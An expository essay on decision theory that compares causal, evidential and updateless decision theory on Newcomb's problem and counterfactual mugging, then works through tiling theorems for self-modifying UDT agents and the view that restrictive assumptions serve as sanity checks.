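# Technical assumptions as sanity checks in decision theory: self-modification, learning, and how to judge a theory when its assumptions fail

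## Background: decision procedures, self-modification and learning

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, as long as it has beliefs and preferences and acts on them. A decision procedure is a rule that takes the agent's beliefs, preferences and available actions and returns an action. Philosophers mostly compare these procedures on single problems. Some theorists also study how a procedure performs over time. They ask whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep its current procedure, and whether an agent that starts out ignorant would learn to act well.

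Their answers are theorems that hold only under certain conditions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove that agents of a certain kind never strictly prefer to rewrite themselves, provided that the world does not reward or punish an agent for how it thinks. Without that condition the theorem fails, because a world could penalize every agent that does not rewrite itself. With it, a sceptic can object that the theorists have assumed away the cases in which an agent would be tempted to do so. Demski grants part of this objection. In the discussion of his essay *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, he remarks that such results will always depend on assumptions, so the question is when a procedure preserves itself, not whether it does. A reader may then wonder whether the proof shows something about the decision procedure or only about the convenient world in which the theorists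 placed it.

### Expected utility, priors and policies

The usual way to compare actions is by expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of using the wrong probabilities. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as fixed when studying would raise it. The average has to use the probability of each outcome *if* the agent takes the action, and much of decision theory is a dispute over what that "if" means.

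An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it observes anything. A Bayesian agent starts with a large collection of hypotheses about the world and, after each observation, gives more weight to those that predicted it better. Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. A toss that lands heads raises the probability that the coin is two-headed from 1/2 to 2/3, and one that lands tails lowers it to zero.

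A policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. After its observation, an updateful agent picks the action that looks best by its revised probabilities. An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best by its prior, which is the one it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. In ordinary life the two agents nearly always act the same way, because the best plan for rain is to do whatever will look best once it rains. They can choose differently when what an agent would do after one observation affects what it receives after another.

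### Three decision theories and two problems

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action that causes the best expected outcome, holding fixed everything the action doesn't influence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action with the best expected outcome when each outcome is weighted by its probability given that the agent takes the action, whether or not the action causes it. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to, judging by its prior, if it had considered that it might end up in this situation.

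CDT and EDT lead to different choices in a problem that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A reliable predictor studies a person and then sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the person to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expects the person to take both. The predictor fills the boxes and leaves before the person chooses whether to take the opaque box alone or both.

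| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars, and let the predictor be right 99% of the time, as in the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss in *Functional Decision Theory*. For EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the evidential agent takes one box. The causal agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If *q* is its probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *q* is. It therefore takes both, and it usually leaves with $1,000 because the predictor has usually foreseen this choice. An updateless agent evaluates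 the two plans from before the prediction, when taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so it takes one box.

By the same arithmetic, CDT and EDT disagree once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Because this threshold is so low, Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that someone could stage the problem with present technology, using only statistical patterns in who chooses what.

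Philosophers have argued about the answer for fifty-seven years, by Neal's count, without reaching agreement. Defenders of CDT grant that people who take one box end up richer, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory is a close relative of UDT, accept that a problem can do that. For example, a predictor could pay all and only the agents that always pick the action whose name comes first in the alphabet, and this would not be a good reason to adopt that rule. But they deny that Newcomb's predictor is like this, because she responds to what the agent will choose, however it reaches that choice. Neal sides with CDT throughout, and holds that people should take both boxes in any version of the problem that could really happen. He thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. In that case, he argues,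 CDT itself favours taking one box, because the person choosing cannot tell whether she is the simulation.

EDT and UDT agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so. The agent knows all this, the coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

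Paying now costs $10 and brings in nothing. An agent that follows CDT or EDT has updated on seeing heads, so it gives the tails branch no weight and refuses. Under the prior probabilities, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45 and refusing is worth nothing, so the updateless agent pays. (Nesov's own stakes were $100 and $10,000, which makes paying worth $4,950.) The refusal is awkward for the updateful theories because agents that follow them would have welcomed the deal before the toss. The *Updateless Decision Theory* entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared, classes such a reversal as a dynamic inconsistency.

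A problem with the same structure can arise without Omega. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's payoffs give him reason to answer honestly, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons. If Alice shows a low card, *p* is zero and she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high and she loses a dollar, so the policy loses 50 cents a game on average. If her policy is never to show her card, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents whichever card she holds. Under this better policy, Alice gives up 25 cents when she holds a low card in order to reduce what she would have lost had she drawn a high one.

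### Self-modification, trust and learning

Suppose that an agent following CDT can rewrite its decision procedure, and learns on Monday that a predictor will examine it on Tuesday and put it in front of Newcomb's boxes on Wednesday. Rewriting the procedure on Monday would causally affect the prediction, so CDT favours becoming an agent that takes one box. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), state the general result that whenever an agent is about to face a situation in which CDT performs poorly, CDT recommends that the agent stop using CDT. They call this defect "unstable under reflection" and "not self-recommending", terms taken from earlier work by Brian Skyrms and Christopher Meacham.

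CDT recommends replacing itself with a strange procedure that evaluates every later choice by the causal relations as they stood at the moment of rewriting. An agent that rewrote itself on Monday would take one box if the predictor examined it on Tuesday, but both boxes if the predictor had examined it on Sunday.

Demski and colleagues hold that a decision theory which recommends switching to another is "in some sense inconsistent". This is plausible because choosing a decision procedure is itself a choice, and here the theory recommends against using itself. But the qualifier "in some sense" is needed, because a causal decision theorist can accept all of this and keep the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the position that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box would still be irrational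 when faced with the problem. Someone who judges an act separately from the disposition to perform it has no reason to expect the two judgments to match, so the self-modification test has force only for those who think they should.

Demski and colleagues divide an agent into moments, each of which makes a single decision. They call one moment the trustor and another the trustee; in self-modification, the trustor is the earlier of the two. The trustor trusts the trustee if it does not prefer to modify the trustee when given the opportunity. Trust is relative to a set of possible modifications, since an agent may be content to leave its successor (the later or modified agent that it leaves in place or creates) alone when the options are few, but still want a change that was not among them. A decision procedure tiles if an agent using it never strictly prefers to modify its successor away from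 that procedure. The term comes from the way a tile repeats across a plane. A procedure can tile even if an agent using it is indifferent between leaving itself alone and making a change that would not affect its behaviour.

CDT does not tile, as Newcomb's problem shows. Counterfactual mugging is a problem for EDT too, because before the toss an evidential agent would bind its successor to pay. UDT looks like the natural candidate. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* recounts, from a critic's perspective, the intuitive argument that an agent which already honours every commitment it would have wanted to make gains nothing by binding or rewriting itself. This is not a proof, and even such an agent could gain by rewriting itself in a world that rewards agents for doing so. The theorems therefore need a fairness assumption, which says that outcomes depend on what an agent does or would do, not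 on how it computes its choice. In an example from Demski and colleagues, punishing agents for walking east is fair, because they can walk another way, but punishing them for being written in C++ rather than Python is unfair.

Tiling concerns how an agent judges its successor using its own probabilities, so an agent with absurd beliefs could pass the test. A learning guarantee concerns how well the agent actually does. Typically the theorist specifies a range of possible environments, supposes that the agent is in one of them without knowing which, and proves that over a long enough run it does nearly as well as if it had known from the start. The shortfall is called regret. Such proofs commonly assume realizability, which means that the agent gives the true environment positive probability. An agent that has ruled out the truth in advance may never find it, however much it observes. The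 proofs also commonly exclude traps, which are actions that do irreversible harm, because an agent that learns by trial and error may take one. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight, is a well-known case. According to Demski and Garrabrant, AIXI's predictions have a guarantee that does not require realizability, but all existing proofs that it *acts* well do require it.

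### Three roles an assumption can play

An assumption may describe the world, in which case we can ask whether it is true. It may simplify the mathematics, in which case its truth matters less than whether the conclusion would hold without it. Or it may specify the cases in which a theory should do well. A critic who finds a case that violates this last kind of assumption must still show that doing badly there counts against the theory.

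Neal's list of conditions for Newcomb's problem contains all of these. The condition that the predictor belongs to the physical world and cannot see the future is a description. The condition that utility rises in proportion to money is, in Neal's words, "just a convenience", because one can change the sums in the boxes to keep the ratios the same for a person who cares less about each further dollar. He treats the predictor's exact accuracy similarly, relaxing it to a narrow range for versions that could really happen. The condition that participants care only about the money from a single round is needed for the problem to separate the theories. If they expected to play again, taking one box now might cause a better prediction next time, and CDT could recommend it for that reason.

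Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the standard defence of simplifying assumptions with an imagined exchange. A programmer objects that a theorist's model is too slow for anyone to run, and the theorist replies that the point is to understand something that also occurs in programs people do run. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that studying AIXI may teach us little about an agent that is a small part of the world it reasons about. AIXI is far larger than any environment it considers, and this simplification removes the difficulty they wanted to study.

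Fairness belongs mainly to the third role. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They concede that no decision theory does best everywhere, because a mind reader could always give a million dollars to agents that follow a rival theory, and they claim only that their own theory is superior on fair problems. They also admit that the boundary of fairness is hard to draw. Suppose someone punishes every agent that acts as a copy of one particular agent, Fiona, would act. The problem technically meets the definition because the punishment depends only on behaviour, but Fiona can never win it, while other agents can.

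An assumption's role can also change from one setting to another. Realizability reads as a description, and Demski and Garrabrant call it a "technical convenience" when a single agent faces an environment that does not reason about the agent. They point out that realizability can be inconsistent when several agents must predict one another, because each agent's correct hypothesis would have to contain the other agents, including their hypotheses about that agent.

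## Tiling theorems for updateless decision theory, assumption by assumption

When Demski wrote *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, he knew of no theorem supporting the intuition that an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself. In March 2025, he and his colleagues offered three, and a variant in an appendix. They call these mathematical sketches and say which ones they find unconvincing.

Earlier tiling theorems concerned agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, was a serious obstacle for such agents, but the theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. The earlier results also needed convenient environments, in which the agents could prove "some basic nice properties" about their surroundings (Soares 2014, *Tiling agents in causal graphs*).

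The 2025 theorems cover two versions of UDT, both due to Wei Dai. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and follows the one with the highest expected utility. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, taking the best response to the current observation, still judged by the prior. *V*(π) is the expected utility, by the prior, of "my policy is π", and *V*(*x*) is the expected utility of "I do *x* in response to this observation". The agent can suppose either of these without contradiction because it does not know what it will do until it has finished deciding. In counterfactual mugging, both versions give paying a value of $45, and both pay.

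### Self-modifying actions and their twins

Demski and colleagues define a self-modifying action as one that does something in the world and also fixes how the agent will respond to one or more observations. Their example is a robot that alters its own circuits with a soldering iron. Every such action has a twin that looks the same to an outside observer but changes nothing inside the agent. For the robot, the twin is pretending to solder.

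We can use the twins to work out the *effective policy* of an agent that modifies itself. We replace a self-modifying action in its policy with the action's twin, write into the policy the responses that the modification would have forced, and repeat until no self-modifying action is left. Suppose a robot expects Omega's coin toss on Tuesday. Its policy is to refuse to pay, but also to solder in a circuit on Monday that will make it pay if the coin lands heads. The circuit overrides the refusal, so the effective policy is to pretend to solder on Monday and then to pay on heads, and under both policies Omega finds a robot that would pay.

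This procedure must end, and the order in which one removes the modifications must not matter. The theorems therefore exclude decision problems in which two modifications force different responses to the same observation, or in which modifications force one another in an endless loop. They also exclude modifications whose effects depend on the current policy, and those that might fail. Demski returns to this last restriction in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), which describes a follow-up paper where every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

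### UDT 1.1 and Policy Fairness

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness: two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. In symbols, if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then *V*(π₁) = *V*(π₂).

**Theorem 1.** Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.

For the proof, let π be any policy that contains a self-modifying action. Its effective policy eff(π) contains none, so eff(π) is its own effective policy. Since π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, they have the same expected utility by Policy Fairness, so the agent can do just as well without modifying itself. In the robot's case, soldering a circuit that makes it pay is worth $45, and so is being a robot that pays without the circuit.

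An agent that is indifferent between modifying itself and staying as it is might still modify itself. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier sketch of a tiling theorem for agents that look one step ahead, deals with this by having the agent break ties in favour of its current way of choosing.

The probabilities in *V* are the agent's own, so Policy Fairness is an assumption about what the agent believes. A robot that wrongly suspected Omega of paying a bonus for real soldering would want to solder, even if the world were fair. Theorem 1 would hold for a robot that wrongly believed the world was fair, but that robot would leave itself alone and miss a bonus that was on offer.

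### Why every tiling theorem needs a fairness assumption

Demski and colleagues think every tiling theorem needs some assumption of this kind. To see why, let *D* be any procedure that maximizes expected utility. Suppose an inspector will look inside the agent at noon and pay it $1,000 unless she finds *D*. An agent that uses *D* knows about the inspection and can install a different procedure in the morning. It expects $1,000 if it switches and nothing if it doesn't, so it strictly prefers to switch. Its reasoning contains no error, because *D* is meant to find the most profitable action, and here that action is to replace *D*.

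One can imagine such an inspector for every procedure of this type, so none tiles in every possible environment. A machine with the fixed rule "never alter yourself" would, but only because it ignores what it stands to gain or lose, and so it would keep its rule however bad the rule was.

The proof of Theorem 1 uses only half of Policy Fairness, namely that self-modifying policies are worth *no more* than their effective policies. They can be worth less without affecting the proof. For example, a world that charged robots for real soldering but not for pretending would be unfair, but it would give UDT 1.1 no reason to solder. The worlds that break the theorem are those that reward an agent for internal differences that don't affect its behavior.

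In the discussion under *Probabilistic Tiling*, a commenter suggested that fairness need not be assumed separately if the agent's payoff was a function of its actions alone. The post's author answered with a counterexample. Suppose the environment has a built-in prediction of what an expected-utility maximizer would do, and gives a low payoff to exactly those actions. The payoff depends only on the actions, since any agent that took them would do badly. But when the maximizer supposes that it will take some action, it learns that this is the action with the low payoff, so the action's expected utility drops. If it could rewire itself to produce the same action in some other way, it would no longer have this reason to expect a low payoff. The commenter accepted this and revised the assumption to say that the payoff of a course of action must be uncorrelated with certain facts about which policies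 would choose it. The predictor here resembles the one who punished everyone who acted as Fiona would.

### The Vingean principle

Demski and colleagues call Theorem 1 "not very satisfying". UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in a single maximization, so no part of the agent ever has to trust another. If it repeats the calculation before each decision, it gets the same policy table and takes the action listed for its situation.

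It is also an unrealistic way to build an agent. With twenty possible observations and two actions for each, there are 2²⁰ policies, more than a million, and any real agent faces vastly more than twenty observations. It cannot settle every response in advance. It has to do some new thinking when a situation arises, so its earlier self will not have known what it was going to do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who began the study of tiling in 2013, turned this into a requirement they called the *Vingean principle*. A tiling result must allow for a trustor that cannot predict what the trustee will do and must reach its trust by reasoning about the trustee's general properties. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. She would not bother if she expected her further thoughts to aim at losing the game, but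 she cannot know what those thoughts will be without already having had them.

Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, which invites others to work on tiling, makes the same point about trust in general, that it is easy to trust someone if you can anticipate everything they will do. He therefore sets aside tiling results that rely on reflective oracles, mathematical devices that let a computation look up the output of any computation, including itself. He compares this ability to prophecy.

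UDT 1.0 is a better candidate. When it responds to one observation, it is still uncertain how it would respond to the others, so it can trust or distrust those responses.

### UDT 1.0 and the button game

This uncertainty causes a problem, as Dai noticed soon after he proposed UDT 1.0. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with a game. An agent presses either a red button or a green one. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of this, tells it that this is its second try, and asks it to choose again. The agent, which knows the rules throughout, receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each.

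Let *r* be the probability that the agent assigns to pressing red on the *other* try, and suppose that *r* is the same whichever button it is now considering. Pressing red is worth 5*r* dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − *r*), so red is worth more when *r* is above 2/3. An agent with *r* = 0.9 values red at $4.50 and green at $1. It presses red on both tries and gets $5, although it could have had $10. UDT 1.1 avoids this by comparing the four possible policies, which are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green twice.

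UDT 1.0 goes wrong here only because the experimenter tells it which try it is on. Otherwise, the two tries would count as one observation, a single response would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would pick green. It would also pick green if it were sure that its two presses would match, since it would then be comparing $10 with $5.

Now suppose that on its first try the agent can also press green and rewire itself to press green on the second. This option is worth $10, and at *r* = 0.9 no other option is worth more than $4.50, so a UDT 1.0 agent strictly prefers to rewire itself. The game is fair, because it pays only for button presses. Fairness is therefore not enough to make UDT 1.0 tile. The theorist must also assume that the agent has no such trouble coordinating with itself, because otherwise the agent will want to become more like UDT 1.1.

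Demski and colleagues first try an assumption called Policy Coordination. Let π₀ be the policy the agent actually follows. If another policy π is at least as good overall, then each of π's actions, considered alone, must look at least as good as π₀'s action for the same observation. In symbols, if *V*(π) ≥ *V*(π₀), then *V*(π(*o*)) ≥ *V*(π₀(*o*)) for every observation *o*. The button game violates this when *r* = 0.9, because pressing green twice is worth more than pressing red twice, but green looks worse than red on each try.

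**Theorem 2.** If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold, UDT 1.0 never rates a self-modifying action strictly above every ordinary one.

To prove it, suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action in response to some observation, so that its policy π₀ contains that action. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy eff(π₀) is exactly as good as π₀ overall. By Policy Coordination, eff(π₀)'s response to this observation must then look at least as good as the self-modification. But effective policies contain no self-modifying actions, so this response is an ordinary action, which contradicts the strict preference.

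The authors write that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". Under Policy Fairness, some policy without self-modification is equally good overall, and under Policy Coordination, each of that policy's actions is good enough taken singly. Together, these assumptions nearly amount to the conclusion. The proof uses nothing about how UDT 1.0 decides except that the agent takes the action it rates highest, and the agent never thinks about its own decision procedure.

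### Five narrower assumptions

In their third theorem, the agent does this thinking. The theorem is easiest to follow if we picture two moments, *now* and *later*, although the formalism has only two different observations and no explicit notion of time. The agent is now considering a self-modifying action *m*, which will force the action *f* later. The twin of *m* is *m̂*, and *N* is the set of actions that are not self-modifying. *V*(*x*) is the expected utility of doing *x* now, and *V*(*x*, *y*) is the expected utility of doing *x* now and *y* later.

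The agent also needs to think about later actions that it can describe but not identify. A chess player can consider the supposition "I will play the move that looks best to me" without knowing which move it is. Two descriptions of this kind matter:

- *s* is the single best later action: whichever action has the highest expected utility as a later response, taken by itself. This is the action that UDT 1.0 selects.
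- *j* is the later half of the best joint plan: one looks at every pair of an action *x* in *N* now and an action *y* later, finds the pair with the highest *V*(*x*, *y*), and takes its *y*.

The assumptions can now be stated.

*Limited Self-Modification.* A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, which is different from the one the agent is currently responding to. The response it forces is not itself self-modifying. In symbols, *m* modifies only the pair (later, *f*), and *f* is in *N*.

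*Fine-Grained Fairness.* Modifying yourself to do *f* later is worth exactly as much as pretending to and doing *f* anyway: *V*(*m*) = *V*(*m̂*, *f*).

*Faith in Joint Argmax.* An "argmax" is the option with the highest value. The agent expects at least as much from supposing that it will later do *j*, whatever *j* turns out to be, as from any specific pair of actions it can name: max *V*(*x*, *j*) ≥ max *V*(*x*, *y*), where *x* ranges over *N* and *y* over every later action.

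*Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that the single best later action is also its half of the best joint plan. In symbols, the probability that *s* = *j* is 1.

*Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that its later action will be *s*. It doesn't need to know which action *s* is. It knows only that it runs UDT 1.0 and that UDT 1.0 picks the action with the highest expected utility.

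**Theorem 3.** Under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

The proof starts with the value of the self-modifying action and replaces it, step by step, with quantities each at least as large as the last, until it reaches the value of the best ordinary action.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| *V*(*m*) = *V*(*m̂*, *f*) | Fine-Grained Fairness; by Limited Self-Modification there is only one forced response to consider |
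| ≤ max *V*(*x*, *f*), over *x* in *N* | The twin *m̂* is one of the actions in *N* |
| ≤ max *V*(*x*, *y*), over *x* in *N* and every *y* | The forced action *f* is one of the possible later actions |
| ≤ max *V*(*x*, *j*), over *x* in *N* | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| = max *V*(*x*, *s*), over *x* in *N* | Action Coordination |
| = max *V*(*x*), over *x* in *N* | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

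The first three lines say little about trust. They amount to the observation that a forced action cannot beat the best plan the agent could make if it controlled both moments. The fourth line replaces the named later action in that plan with a description of it. By Action Coordination, this description picks out the same action as "whatever UDT 1.0 will choose". Finally, the agent is already certain that it will do what UDT 1.0 chooses, so supposing it adds nothing, and the later action drops out of the formula. What remains is the value of acting now and leaving its later self alone. (In the published proof, Faith in Joint Argmax appears as "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and Action Coordination as "Weak Action Coordination".)

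Unlike Theorem 2, this meets the Vingean principle, at least in outline. The agent infers that its later action will come from a procedure it has reason to trust, without having to know what that action will be.

### What each assumption contributes

Variants of the button game can break the assumptions one at a time. Let *m* be the action of pressing green on the first try while rewiring oneself to press green on the second. When all the assumptions hold, the agent is sure it will press green on the second try anyway. Pressing green on the first try is then worth $10 with or without the rewiring, so the agent has no reason to prefer *m*.

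Fine-Grained Fairness fails if the experimenter looks inside the agent and pays an extra dollar for real rewiring. Then *m* is worth $11 and pretending is worth $10, so the agent rewires itself even though it would have pressed green anyway. A fine for rewiring would be harmless because, as in Theorem 1, the chain only requires that *V*(*m*) be no greater than *V*(*m̂*, *f*).

Now suppose, as in the original difficulty, that the experimenter is fair but the agent assigns probability 0.9 to pressing red on the second try. Action Coordination fails because red is the best single action on the second try, while the best joint plan includes green. The agent prefers the $10 that *m* guarantees to the $4.50 it expects from pressing red.

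Demski and colleagues acknowledge that some assumption about coordination has to stay, but the one in Theorem 3 is weaker than the one they started with. The appendix proves a variant of the theorem under what they call Naive Action Coordination, which requires that learning what the agent does at one observation never changes which action is best at another. The button game always violates this, because red is the best reply to red and green is the best reply to green. Action Coordination, Theorem 3's assumption, allows the game as long as green is the better choice on a single try, which is true whenever *r* is below 2/3. The variant's conclusion is slightly stronger, because it shows that a self-modifying action is never better than its own twin, while Theorem 3 shows only that *some* ordinary action is at least as good.

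Limited Self-Modification matters because the other assumptions cover only two moments at a time. Suppose the game has a third try, with $10 for three greens and $5 for three reds, and the agent is practically certain that it will press red on each of the other two. For any two tries, the third press is almost surely red, so red on both is the best joint plan and red is the best single choice on each. Every pair of tries is therefore well coordinated. Rewiring only one later press to green would be worthless, as the theorem leads one to expect, but rewiring both would be worth $10, against $5 for leaving things as they are, so the agent would strictly prefer to rewire both.

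The authors call this restriction "obviously severe" and expect that others will be able to weaken it a great deal. They doubt that it can be removed entirely, particularly for agents that learn. If a modification permanently changed infinitely many of an agent's responses, the agent would never finish observing the consequences, so it could never learn from experience whether the change was good.

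Knowledge of Decision Procedure can fail through ordinary unreliability. For example, the agent may be certain that its procedure will select green on the second try, but think there is a one in ten chance that a worn contact will make it press red instead. Pressing green now is worth $9. Modifications always work in this formalism, so *m* is still worth $10, and the agent prefers it. A real agent would presumably also worry that the modification might fail.

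The agent may also depart from its procedure on purpose. Many learning agents explore, which means they sometimes try an action that doesn't look best in order to find out what it does. *Probabilistic Tiling* notes that exploration blocks its version of the argument, because one can no longer infer that the action taken was at least as good as the alternatives. But the argument also relies on expectations of the form "if I did this, I would get that", and exploration keeps those expectations sensible for actions the agent would otherwise never take. The post describes this as a tension and does not resolve it.

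### Knowing how good a move is before finding it

Demski and colleagues worry most about the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption. Suppose the agent is certain that its second press will belong to the best joint plan, but only 90% sure that this press will be green. It then values "press green now, and later do my half of the best plan" at 0.9 × $10 = $9, while it values "press green now and green later" at $10. Because it values the description less than the action described, it prefers to rewire itself and gain the extra dollar, even if its second press would have been green anyway.

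In such a small game it would be odd for an agent to be unsure which plan is best. It is perfectly normal when there are thousands of options and the agent has not yet compared them. The authors say that their assumption is like knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. Everyone who plays chess has some faith in their future moves, but it is rarely this exact. A player may be confident of choosing well and still prefer a guaranteed draw to whatever she will come up with under time pressure. Demski and colleagues conclude that the assumption is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle", since the agent is spared from knowing its later action but has to value it as accurately as if it did. (How much this costs depends on the size of the error. According to an unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an agent whose faith falls short by a certain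 amount can expect to gain at most that amount by modifying itself.)

The inequality in the assumption is one-sided, so an agent that overestimates its own later choices also satisfies it. Such an agent will choose not to modify itself just as readily as one that judges those choices correctly. Theorem 3 therefore gives conditions under which an agent will trust itself, but it doesn't show that this trust is warranted.

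An agent can also lack faith in its choices for reasons unrelated to how long it has to think. *Probabilistic Tiling* makes an assumption similar to Faith in Joint Argmax, that the expected utility of "I take an action" equals that of the particular action the agent ends up taking. A CDT agent can violate this assumption when it plays matching pennies against an excellent predictor. In this game, one player tries to choose the same side of a coin as the other, who tries to choose a different side. After many losses, the CDT agent notices that the side it did not choose would have won each time, so it starts to randomize. It ends up valuing heads and tails at one half each, but it values "whichever one I choose" at zero because it always loses. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about the prediction values all three at zero, so it has no such discrepancy. UDT, as Demski and colleagues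 formulate it, evaluates its actions this way.

Demski and colleagues point out another weakness in the proof of Theorem 3. Several of the assumptions put one expectation inside another, so the agent has to assign probabilities to facts about those same probabilities. Allowing this without restriction leads to contradictions. In 2013, Paul Christiano and others worked out a framework that avoids them, but no computer could run it. Demski and colleagues trace both this problem and the chess problem to *computational uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not had time to compute. They think any realistic tiling theorem will need a theory of agents with this kind of uncertainty.

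The agent must also know exactly which responses each self-modifying action forces, though this requirement does not appear among the numbered assumptions. The proof uses this list of forced responses to compare the forced action *f* with the other actions the agent could take later. *Probabilistic Tiling* shows what happens without such a list. In its example, a fair world rewards you for performing the "hamster dance". You half remember the steps, and you could hand yourself over to a program that knows them perfectly. If you could work out the program's next move, you would copy it and remain as you are. If you can't, "do what the program does" has a higher expected utility than any particular movement you could name, so you have a reason to let the program replace you, even though your reward doesn't depend on how you think.

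That post therefore has to assume that the agent can compute what any rival policy would do next. Demski and colleagues build the same knowledge into their definition of a self-modifying action, though they remark that a more realistic agent would work this out from an understanding of what it was doing to its own source code. So their agent can trust a later self whose actions it cannot foresee, but only when it knows exactly what every available modification would make it do. Theorem 3 does not cover modifications that produce a successor whose better thinking makes its choices unpredictable to the agent.

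## The view that restrictive assumptions are sanity checks

Theorem 3 needs five numbered assumptions and an agent that knows exactly what every available modification would make it do. No real agent meets all these conditions. In August 2024, before the paper came out, Demski explained why someone might still want such a theorem, in the discussion under *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*.

A commenter argued that UDT probably does not tile, because an agent's later decision may correlate with different facts from its earlier decision to bind itself. Demski replied that a suitable assumption would exclude this case, and they agreed that it was a big assumption. He said that decision theorists need several significant assumptions to get clean results at all. In his view, these results will not apply exactly to the real world, but they do show that a theory "at least behaves sanely" in easier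 cases. He recommended that theorists prove what they can about tiling and learning under the assumptions they need, with some concern for how restrictive these are, and then check whether the theory's behaviour is "at least somewhat reasonable" in other cases.

Demski calls the assumptions "sanity checks", a programmer's term for a quick test that catches gross errors. Someone who has written a program to sort lists might first run it on a list that is already in order. If the program scrambles the list, it is broken. If the list comes out unchanged, the program may still be useless, since one that did nothing would have passed too. (Strictly speaking, the theorem is the check, and the assumption picks out the easy case.)

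### Two tests

On this view, a decision theory must do well in the favourable case where the assumptions hold, and failure there discredits it. When they don't hold, it only has to behave sensibly, although no theorem covers its behaviour.

CDT fails the first test. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, the agent understands the situation, and any change it makes to itself will work. CDT still recommends rewriting itself, and its defenders cannot blame this on an unfair world or a confused agent. Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that the tiling requirement "rules out a lot of proposals, including most existing decision theories", but adds that this matters only to someone convinced that tiling is an important requirement. Such a person must also agree about which cases are favourable, and a causal decision theorist who thinks Newcomb's problem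 rewards irrationality will not count it as one.

Demski's second test is more lenient. UDT passes if it still seems to choose its successor "in a reasonable way given the situation", even if it no longer tiles without the assumptions. He would prefer a more general theory that tiles under weaker assumptions, and thinks it quite plausible that UDT needs generalizing. But he expects his own generalization would still need an assumption that excludes the commenter's counterexample.

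It makes sense not to insist on tiling here, because tiling can fail for trivial reasons. Suppose the world is fair except that someone pays the robot from the last section one cent for real soldering. Its procedure no longer tiles, even if the new circuit only makes it do what it would have done anyway. We have to look at the successor to learn whether something has gone wrong.

Demski takes the same attitude to other assumptions. He proposes in his essay that an agent should be able to revise its prior as it works out which prior it endorses. Another commenter asked why we should expect nobody to punish an agent for doing this. Demski answered that he was comfortable assuming no punishment for the sake of clean results, as long as the theory seemed to handle the possibility of punishment "somewhat sanely". He makes a similar point in a footnote about the assumption that there are no traps.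 Nobody believes this of the real universe, he writes, but theorists may need it to study how agents learn.

### What passing the first test shows

A tiling theorem does not determine what the agent will do if one of the theorem's assumptions fails. Two procedures could satisfy the same theorem and still choose very different successors in an unfair world.

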